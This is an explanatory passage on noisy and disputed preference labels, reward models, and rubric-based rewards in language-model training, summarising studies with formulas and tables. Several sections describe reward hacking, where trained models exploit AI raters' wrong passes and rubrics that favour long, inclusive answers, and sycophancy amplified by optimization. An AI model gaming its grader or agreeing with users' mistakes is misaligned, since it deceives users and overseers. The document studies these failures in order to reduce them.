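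Accuracy can also fail to reveal errors in the labels. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on Anthropic's preference data after randomly reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points but changed the predicted winner in 11% of pairs, though some of those changes could come from ordinary variation between training runs. Wu also describes a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback dataset that nobody noticed until months after the dataset's release. Correcting it changed the preferred response in nearly half of examples.

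### Random flips

Suppose raters know which response they prefer but record the wrong one with probability e. If a share p of them truly prefers A, the share of labels for A is:

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

Two raters with the same preference disagree when exactly one of them slips, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 27% therefore corresponds to a flip rate of only 16%. The effect on reward gaps is:

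| True share preferring A | Share of labels for A | True gap | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 53% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| 95% | 81% | 2.94 | 1.42 |

If fewer than half the labels are flipped, the reward model still gives the more popular response the higher reward. But flipped labels shrink the gaps between rewards, and they shrink large gaps most. Developers can partly compensate by optimizing harder against the smaller rewards.

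Random flips reduce the information in each label, so a developer needs more labels to learn the same preference. If each label has probability e of being flipped, flips multiply the difference between the two responses' shares of the labels by 1 − 2e. The number of labels needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so each label carries roughly (1 − 2e)² as much information as a clean one. If flips are the only source of disagreement, this equals 2A − 1, where A is the rate at which two raters agree. A developer then needs about 2.2 times as many labels at 73% agreement as with perfect raters, and nearly four times as many at 63%. The approximation works best for close pairs, and the loss is greater for one-sided preferences.

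The formula predicts that a reward model's average gap will halve by the time 25% of labels are flipped. Wu's smaller model, with 86 million parameters, behaved much as the table predicts, and its gap halved at 16%. The larger model, with 2 billion parameters, reached that point only at 33%, so it was probably not fitting the vote shares exactly.

Wu also reversed the labels of either the closest 30% of pairs or the clearest 30%. Reversing the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the clear ones left it largely intact. Wu concludes that noise on close pairs is especially harmful. But reversing every label in a group teaches the model a consistent error, whereas real raters usually split on close pairs, so their mistakes partly cancel out.

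### How much noise training can tolerate

The more important test is whether the trained language model gets worse. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model to label pairs of summaries and chatbot replies, and treated its labels as correct. They then flipped between 5% and 50% of the labels. They trained a smaller language model on the result with DPO, which learns directly from pairs without a separate reward model, and measured how often the large reward model scored the trained model's responses above those of the untrained version.

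Below 30% flips, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. This pattern fits the information formula. At 16% flips, a label carries 46% of its information, which is enough if there is plenty of data, but at 40% it carries only 4%. Even with 45% flips, training helped slightly. Flips concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as the same number spread at random, which is another reason to doubt Wu's conclusion.

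Gao and colleagues say that 20% to 40% of the labels in real preference data are noisy. If these figures come from comparing labels with other fallible labels, only about 11% to 28% of labels would be flipped, and their own results show modest damage at those rates.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) also finds that moderate noise does little harm to reward models. With 25% random noise, a model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 0.804 on the benchmark RewardBench, close to its score without added noise. The noise seems to replace labels with random ones, since accuracy falls to 0.532 at 100% noise and would have been far lower if every label were reversed. Around half of the random labels would be right by chance, so 25% noise probably makes only about one label in eight wrong.

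DPO may be more fragile than these results suggest. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that models trained with DPO and the related method SimPO got worse quickly as more labels were flipped, while training methods designed for noisy labels held up better. The flips in that study depended on features of the pair, such as length, so the model could learn a false pattern from them.

Noise can also make a reward model easier to exploit. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) simulated human raters with 13 AI raters and flipped 25% of their choices. As training raised the reward, the language model's responses improved and then got worse, as they did with human labels. This decline, called over-optimization, did not appear when a single, very consistent GPT-4 rater gave the labels. That rater agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did, so its labels looked equally good by that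 measure. But it also evaluated the trained model. If the rater had a bias, training would have exploited it, and the rater would have scored the result as an improvement.

Asking raters to explain their choices may not reveal mistakes. Wu had 50 people compare responses and sometimes showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as the one they had chosen. They did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and some justified the rejected response in detail. The swaps would have been easier to notice if they could still have seen the two responses side by side.

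### Pooled opinions

Disagreement can also mean that raters want different things. Suppose half of them always prefer short answers and the other half always prefer detailed ones. The reward model then fits the labels best by giving short and detailed answers the same score, although no rater thinks they are equally good, and more labels will not change this.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes that every pair of responses is compared equally often, with unlimited data and no limit on what the reward model can represent. Training raises a response's reward if it wins more often than the model predicts and lowers it if it wins less often, so the rewards end up in the same order as the average win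 rates.

The Borda count can put a response first even though most raters prefer another one. Suppose raters rank three ways of drying a phone:

| Share of raters | First | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Fan | Silica gel | Rice |
| 40% | Silica gel | Rice | Fan |

Most raters prefer the fan response to the silica gel response. But the fan wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while silica gel wins 70%, because silica gel always beats rice. The reward model therefore scores silica gel highest. Without the rice response in the data, it would have scored the fan highest. Pooled rewards can depend on which other responses a developer happened to collect.

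The Borda count also ignores how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to hear about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. If 80% of raters feel this way, the reward model will score answers that don't mention the grant higher, even though the information is very valuable to the other 20%.

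Random flips are less harmful in this respect. If every comparison has the same flip rate, all the win rates move towards 50% but the Borda ranking stays the same. Siththaranjan's team proved a similar result for random errors in how much raters value each response. If the errors follow the same distribution for every response, the reward model still ranks responses by their average value.

Different instructions have the same effect as different opinions. In Anthropic's data, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers:

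| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model matched the helpfulness labels slightly less often than the first model, and it gave harmful answers the higher score far more often than the second model. Recording which instructions each rater followed would have let the developer train separate models and choose how to combine them.

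### Shared bias

If raters share a bias, the reward model learns it as if it were quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens when raters favour responses that agree with a user's mistaken belief.

Developers usually train a language model to earn high rewards while penalising large changes from the original model. In the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(β × reward) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A larger β means stronger optimization. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing response over a correction 62% of the time. That corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5. If all responses of each type earn the same reward, the trained model will agree with the mistake this often:

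| Strength of optimization (β) | Responses that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 4 | 65% |
| 10 | 97% |

A mild preference among raters can therefore become nearly universal behaviour. Shapira and colleagues prove that optimization makes a model agree more often whenever agreeing responses have a higher average value of e^(β × reward) than corrections do. When optimization is weak (small β), comparing the average rewards is enough. When it is strong (large β), a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can increase agreement even if corrections have the higher average reward.

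To see how common this is, the team wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement earned a higher average reward than correction on 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This supports the theory, although instructing a model to agree or disagree may produce responses it would rarely write otherwise.

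Shapira and colleagues suggest that such sycophancy comes from raters' preferences rather than from a failure of reward modelling. Their experiment does not show this, because it did not examine how raters judged these responses. A reward model might also score a false answer too highly because it lacks the information needed to detect the error.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a mistake. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 would keep agreement at 20%. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect such responses during training, and they have not tested it in practice.

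Raters can also share errors that look random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to changes in a rater's state. For example, if tired raters consistently favour shorter answers, tiredness biases the labels towards short answers instead of adding noise that averages out.

### More pairs or more labels per pair?

If disagreement comes from random flips, labeling new pairs is usually better than relabeling the same ones. Suppose a developer can afford 30,000 labels and 16% are flipped. One label on each of 30,000 pairs carries about as much information as 13,900 clean labels. Three labels on each of 10,000 pairs, reduced to a majority vote, carry about as much as 7,400 clean labels. The majority is wrong only 7% of the time, but the developer has a third as many pairs.

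Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) reach a similar conclusion for image labels in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*. They prove that, if the workers are good enough, their training method works better with many examples labelled once than with fewer examples labelled repeatedly. The method also estimates and accounts for each worker's quality.

More pairs help much less if their errors are systematic. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) added 12 million unfiltered preference pairs to a smaller starting set and found almost no improvement. Additional pairs did help after people and AI models had checked and selected the data. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 290,000 of the selected pairs outperformed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion. If the unfiltered labels had contained only random flips, 12 million of them should have helped too, so they probably contained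 consistent errors or covered material of little use.

Some repeated labels are still necessary. Without them, a developer can't measure agreement or find out which pairs divide raters.

### Soft labels and margins

When a pair has several labels, a developer can train on the share of votes instead of the majority's choice. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) calls these shares soft labels. If q is the share of votes for A, the loss becomes:

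loss = −q × log P(A chosen) − (1 − q) × log P(B chosen)

Training a reward model on the share of votes each response received is the same as averaging the ordinary loss over the individual votes. For a 2–1 vote, the loss is lowest when the preferred response's reward is 0.69 higher than the other's. A majority label treats that vote as unanimous, so training keeps widening the gap. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, graded preferences such as "slightly better" give a tighter bound on the reward model's error than simple choices do when data are limited.

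*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft and majority labels on several datasets, with mixed results for accuracy. Soft labels raised RewardBench accuracy from 77.7% to 79.4% with HelpSteer3 data but lowered it from 75.9% to 71.7% with MultiPref data. Their advantage was clearer in PPO training with the MultiPref reward models. The language model soon began exploiting errors in the reward model trained on majority labels, while the one trained on soft labels was more robust. The two had performed about equally well in best-of-N selection, so that test alone would not have revealed the difference.

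Another option is to require a larger gap when raters agree. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, subtracted a margin from the gap before calculating the loss:

loss = −log P, where P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(gap − margin)))

The gap here is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected response's. To estimate disagreement, the team had Llama 3 70B vote ten times on each pair. A 10–0 vote gave a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote 0.6 and a 5–5 vote 0. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of how ten users would vote rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on questions with several good answers, and stayed at about 0.80 on questions with one correct answer.

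These results are weak evidence because the whole test had only 150 pairs. Also, repeated votes from one AI model measure that model's uncertainty, which may have little to do with how much people disagree.

### Dropping disputed pairs

Developers often discard pairs on which raters disagree, as Nvidia did for its HelpSteer datasets. Whether this helps depends on the type of noise. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs whose two responses had rewards that were far apart. Filtering did not help when labels were flipped purely at random, because clear pairs were flipped as often as close ones. When most of the flipped labels were on close pairs, a moderate filter improved the trained model even though it removed more than half the data. A very strict filter made the model worse.

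A developer would probably gain less, because Gao's team measured closeness with the same reward model that defined the right answers. In practice, a developer has only an imperfect reward model or a few votes per pair to measure closeness.

Close pairs are also useful when their labels are accurate. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that, on a limited budget, labeling pairs with small predicted reward gaps worked better. But the labels in that study came from a simulated rater, and people are much less consistent on close pairs. Together, these findings suggest using close pairs if experts or a reliable check can settle them, and giving them less weight otherwise.

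Treating all disagreement as error can lead to removing too many labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset are noisy. If these were all random flips, no reward model could match more than 61% of the labels, but Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one on the helpfulness labels that matched 72.6% of them. Many of the supposedly noisy labels must therefore follow a pattern. Some may be shared errors, but others may come from raters who followed different instructions or held a minority view. Dropping them would make the dataset look cleaner without showing whose preferences had been removed.

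### Variance-aware reward models

Instead of discarding disagreement, a reward model can predict it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed models that estimate a range of rewards for each response. In one version, each response has a mean reward and a standard deviation, and:

P(A chosen) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(SD of A² + SD of B²))

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the standardised gap into a probability. A developer can then avoid controversial responses by optimizing a low percentile of the predicted range instead of the mean.

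On the jailbreak test, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Using the first percentile reduced this to 20.3% with this version and 13.4% with a more flexible one. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. Using a low percentile makes sense when disagreement signals danger, but it could also penalise a useful answer that only some raters like, such as one about the Pell Grant. The test covered only the reward models, not language models trained with them.

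Fang and colleagues argue that preferences alone can't determine both the mean and the standard deviation. If every mean and standard deviation doubles, all the predicted choices stay the same. They therefore add two yes/no labels for each response, one for whether it exceeds a low standard of quality and one for whether it exceeds a high standard. If 84% of judgments place a response above a low standard of 0 and 50% place it above a high standard of 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. If only 69% place it above the low standard, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

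In practice, the team took these extra labels from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from AI raters. The table shows accuracy for reward models trained on HelpSteer3 data. PPE-P is a benchmark of human preferences.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, majority labels | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Ordinary, soft labels | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and variance | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, extra labels from Skywork | 82.7% | 63.0% |
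| Mean and variance, extra labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Predicting the variance did not help by itself. With the extra labels, the reward models were more accurate, and language models trained against them with PPO improved more steadily. Choosing responses by a low percentile of the predicted reward also worked better than using the mean.

But the extra labels may have helped simply because they came from strong AI models, and the ordinary reward models had no such labels. A fairer test would give an ordinary reward model the same extra labels. Doubling all the values doesn't change which responses have the most variable rewards, so the mathematical problem doesn't fully explain why the version without extra labels did poorly. Because each response's two extra labels came from a single score, they contain no direct information about disagreement between people.

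### Correcting for individual raters

If the data show who gave each score, a developer can correct for differences in how raters use the scale. Raj's method, PEBS, fits a line for each rater:

rater's score = slope × reward + offset

The offset captures how harsh or lenient the rater is, and the slope how widely they spread their scores. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so PEBS moves each one towards the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is:

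weight = variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of this rater's estimate)

Suppose raters' offsets have a variance of 100 and a single rating has an error variance of 400. After four ratings, the error variance of a rater's average is 100, so the weight is 0.5. If that average is 12 points below the overall average, PEBS estimates the rater's offset as −6. If the gap is still 12 points after 16 ratings, the weight is 0.8 and the estimated offset is −9.6.

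Raj tested PEBS on ratings by 1,394 people in PRISM. The typical error of PEBS in predicting a person's scores was 23.3 points out of 100, compared with 25.5 for a single line fitted to everyone. Most of the gain came from correcting the offsets. PEBS needed about five ratings per person to predict better than the single line, and it made predictions worse for 28% of people.

The reward model correctly predicted which of two responses a person preferred 68.3% of the time, both with and without the PEBS correction, because a line with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order. Like a severity correction, PEBS can improve scores but does not resolve disagreement about which response is better.

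Raj also reports benefits in training. In a PPO test, the language model's quality collapsed with the uncorrected reward but not with the corrected one. In a second experiment, Raj relabelled preference pairs with the corrected reward and trained new models on them with DPO. Accuracy on new users' preferences rose by 8.8 percentage points for one model and 12.9 for another. But if the correction keeps each pair of responses in the same order, it can't change their labels. The DPO gains therefore probably came from replacing individual raters' choices with the reward model's predictions, which average over many raters. Relabelling the same pairs with the uncorrected reward would test this.

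## Rewards built from criterion verdicts

A reward model trained on preferences has to learn what makes a response good from raters' choices. Developers can instead write explicit criteria, have an AI rater check every response against them during training, and use the weighted sum of its verdicts as the reward. The quality of the reward depends on how reliably the AI rater judges each criterion and whether the criteria cover what matters.

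### From rubric to reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe a typical version for medical and scientific questions:

1. A strong model reads a question and its reference answer and writes 7 to 20 criteria. It marks each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The researchers turn these categories into weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
3. The model in training writes 16 responses to the question.
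4. An AI rater, GPT-4o-mini, decides which criteria each response meets.
5. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.
6. A reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO compares each response with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

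People can write the criteria, but AI raters usually give the verdicts because training requires so many of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) used eight responses to each of 64 prompts in every training step. Over 300 steps, that came to 153,600 responses, each with its own list of criteria.

### How one criterion can decide the reward

Suppose a rubric for the wet-phone question has five criteria:

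- tells the user to switch the phone off (3 points)
- warns against charging it wet (2 points)
- does not recommend rice (1 point)
- says how long to wait (1 point)
- explains the risks adequately (5 points)

The AI rater always judges the first four correctly, but "adequately" is so vague that its verdict on the fifth is no better than a coin toss. Four responses might then get these rewards:

| Response | Points on the clear criteria | Vague criterion | Total out of 12 | Advantage | Advantage without the vague criterion |
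|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 7 | Not met | 7 | −0.17 | +1.52 |
| X | 5 | Not met | 5 | −1.52 | +0.17 |
| Y | 4 | Met | 9 | +1.18 | −0.51 |
| Z | 3 | Met | 8 | +0.51 | −1.18 |

Training makes W less likely even though it meets every clear criterion, and makes Z, which recommends rice, more likely. The responses differ by at most 4 points on the clear criteria, so any response that passes the vague criterion scores higher than any that fails it.

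A criterion's share of the variance grows with the square of its weight. The vague criterion carries 42% of the points, but if every criterion has a 50% pass rate and the verdicts are independent, it accounts for 25 / (9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 25) = 63% of the variance. The total therefore has a reliability of only 0.38, although four of the five verdicts are perfectly reliable. If the vague criterion were worth 1 point, reliability would be 0.94. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes the related point that unequal weights lower the effective number of criteria. By the usual formula, these five criteria average out independent errors only as well as 3.6 equally weighted ones.

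A bad criterion can do harm even when its weight is small. If all four responses met the same clear criteria, their rewards would differ only because of the vague one. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages would be the same whether that criterion had a weight of 5 points or 1. This situation becomes more likely as the model learns to meet the clear criteria every time.

### Comparisons with holistic rewards

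Gunjal's team trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 others. The table shows the HealthBench scores. For the bottom row, the model that wrote the rubric had access to the reference answer.

| Reward | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Overall score guided by a rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

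The rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 with one. Rubrics written by physicians did about as well as the best generated ones (34.8%). But generated rubrics were much worse than human ones in tests by Zhang and colleagues, where the models had no reference answer.

In both rubric conditions, the AI rater read all the criteria and then gave a single score. In the main experiments, this did better overall than adding up separate verdicts. Its relative improvement over the plain overall score was up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The results are therefore better evidence for telling a rater what to look for than for summing verdicts. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench responses in those experiments, so some of the HealthBench gain could come from learning to exploit its errors, though this can't explain the GPQA gain.

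Gunjal and colleagues also showed that rubrics helped AI raters of every size choose a practitioner-approved answer over an altered copy. They did not measure how reliable the individual verdicts were.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares rewards for following instructions. The researchers had Qwen2.5-72B score each response in a pair 25 times on every checklist item, from 0 to 100, and averaged the scores. For items such as "contains three commas", they also used a short program. They labelled the response with the higher weighted total as preferred and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO.

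| Source of the labels | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Overall score from the same AI rater | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first two tests check whether responses obey explicit constraints, and the other two measure general preference. The clearest evidence for checklists is the comparison with the same AI rater's overall scores, which were also averages of 25. The programs explain only part of the difference, since the FollowBench score was still 73.8 without them. But the paper's title is too broad, because the Skywork reward model did better on both preference tests, and far better on AlpacaEval.

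This study also measured only the final results. Using five scores per item instead of 25 kept most of the benefit, though the gains on FollowBench became less consistent.

### Verdicts that get worse during training

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did measure the verdicts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the AI rater, and compared its verdicts with those of three leading models. The results for medical questions were:

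| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel's majority before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Wrong passes, as a share of all verdicts before training | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Newly passed criteria that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21% throughout |

The 83% agreement rate was measured on responses that the model wrote before training could reward it for exploiting the rater. By the end of training, the panel unanimously judged nearly two thirds of GPT-4o-mini's new passes to be wrong. Developers therefore have to keep checking verdicts during training. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint.

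Mahmoud's team sorted 53,447 wrong passes by cause. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the rater gave credit for something the response implied but never stated, or stated without the required support. In the other 29%, the rater accepted a related idea or topic instead of the required one. For example, a response that says "be careful with electricity" might pass a criterion that requires a warning against charging the phone. The stronger rater made about a seventh as many errors, but the three causes accounted for nearly the same shares.

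### Higher scores, worse answers

Accurate verdicts are not enough if the criteria leave out something important. When Mahmoud's panel compared medical responses using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the stronger rater over the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

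The likely reason is that 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded responses for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The researchers did not test this explanation by changing the balance of criteria, so their evidence is only correlational.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar decline with Qwen3-4B. Training the model with a reward that summed medical criteria raised its score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which measure whether the response gets the main decision right for the user, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses also became about four times as long. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician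 criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in text.

The researchers could predict the problem by editing 300 of the original model's answers, a test any developer could run before training. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. The decline depends on the task. In creative and other writing, the equivalent score rose by 16 points, and AI raters that were not given a rubric strongly preferred the trained model.

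### Combining verdicts differently

The same study blames the sum, because it lets a response make up for missing emergency advice with several easy points. To test this, the researchers changed how the medical reward combined the criteria:

| Reward | Physician criteria | Detailed rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
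| Sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In an all-or-nothing group, a response gets the group's points only if it meets every criterion. The failure conditions cancel a group's points for faults such as delaying urgent care. Both kinds of grouping and a single overall score helped, but even the best reward recovered only 38% of the loss. Adding up verdicts is therefore part of the problem, but probably not the largest part. When trained to imitate example responses from the same dataset, the model scored 66.3 on the physician criteria. It did about as well on the detailed rubrics, but this training lowered its score on a medical exam.

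Grouping also requires more reliable verdicts. If an AI rater judges five criteria separately and gets each right 90% of the time, a response that meets all five will earn the group's points only 59% of the time. The rewritten groups avoid this by having the rater give one verdict on the whole group. But that turns each group into a criterion with several parts, the kind on which Mahmoud's raters most often gave wrong passes.

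In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the sum but leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. Suppose two responses each lead by 4 points, one through a single criterion worth 4 and the other through four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both leads average 2 points, but their standard deviations are 2 and 1. The noisier reward should slow the learning of tricks that satisfy a single criterion, but it would also slow learning to meet a single criterion that matters.

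In *Rubric Dropout*, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with half the criteria dropped scored 57.4% on science questions late in training, as judged by a stronger AI rater, compared with 50.4% without dropout. On medical questions, the scores were 30.1% and 28.2%. The best scores during training were much closer (69.8% and 67.5% for science, 31.5% and 31.2% for medicine). A developer who can run regular checks with a stronger rater would therefore gain more from stopping training at the right time than from dropout. The paper also tests a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which responses to a prompt differ most. This method scored 27.0% on the medical questions, which was worse than changing nothing. Random verdicts also differ a lot between responses, so such a method may favour the least reliable criteria.

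### Weighting and filtering by reliability

*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) objects that equal weights treat criteria about tone as if AI raters judged them as reliably as criteria about format. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) objects that equal weights let several minor criteria outweigh an essential one. These objections can call for opposite changes. "Explains the risks adequately" may be both the most important phone criterion and the least reliable. Lowering its weight makes the reward more reliable but less valid, so it is better to reword it or collect more verdicts on it. Developers also can't assume that experts' weights are right. In 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics examined in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026), the weights tended to be lower for criteria that a panel rated as more necessary.

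*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) replaces the sum with an estimate of each response's quality, based on how hard each criterion is and how well it separates good responses from bad. It is one of the few studies to test the reliability of the reward itself. When the AI rater judged the same responses again, the estimates kept them in the same order more often than summed points did. The estimates were also more stable than summed points when the researchers deliberately corrupted some verdicts. *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) instead ignores a response when two AI raters strongly disagree about it, by setting its reward to the group average.

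Developers can also remove unreliable criteria before using a rubric. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, have at least three AI raters judge a set of responses and give each criterion a score:

measurability = (1 + responses on which all raters agree) / (2 + all responses)

With a cut-off of 0.80, the filter keeps a criterion if the raters agree on 9 of 10 responses (a score of 0.83) and drops it if they agree on only 8 (0.75). On legal tasks, this filter raised the kappa between the AI raters' majority verdicts and human labels from 0.60 to 0.74.

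Part of that rise comes from no longer counting the hard criteria, so it doesn't show that the remaining ones measure quality better. On two sets of financial tasks, the filter removed more than half of the criteria. For legal criteria, measurability correlated only weakly (0.13) with agreement between AI raters and people. The AI raters also passed 56% to 63% of items, while people passed 47%. A criterion that every response meets would easily get through the filter, so the full method also selects criteria that separate strong systems from weak ones.

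*CalibratedRubric* tests the filter only for evaluation. In training, a criterion that raters judge consistently at first may become unreliable once the model learns what the raters will accept. A developer who filters criteria for training should measure them again on responses from the partly trained model and compare some of the verdicts with human ones.
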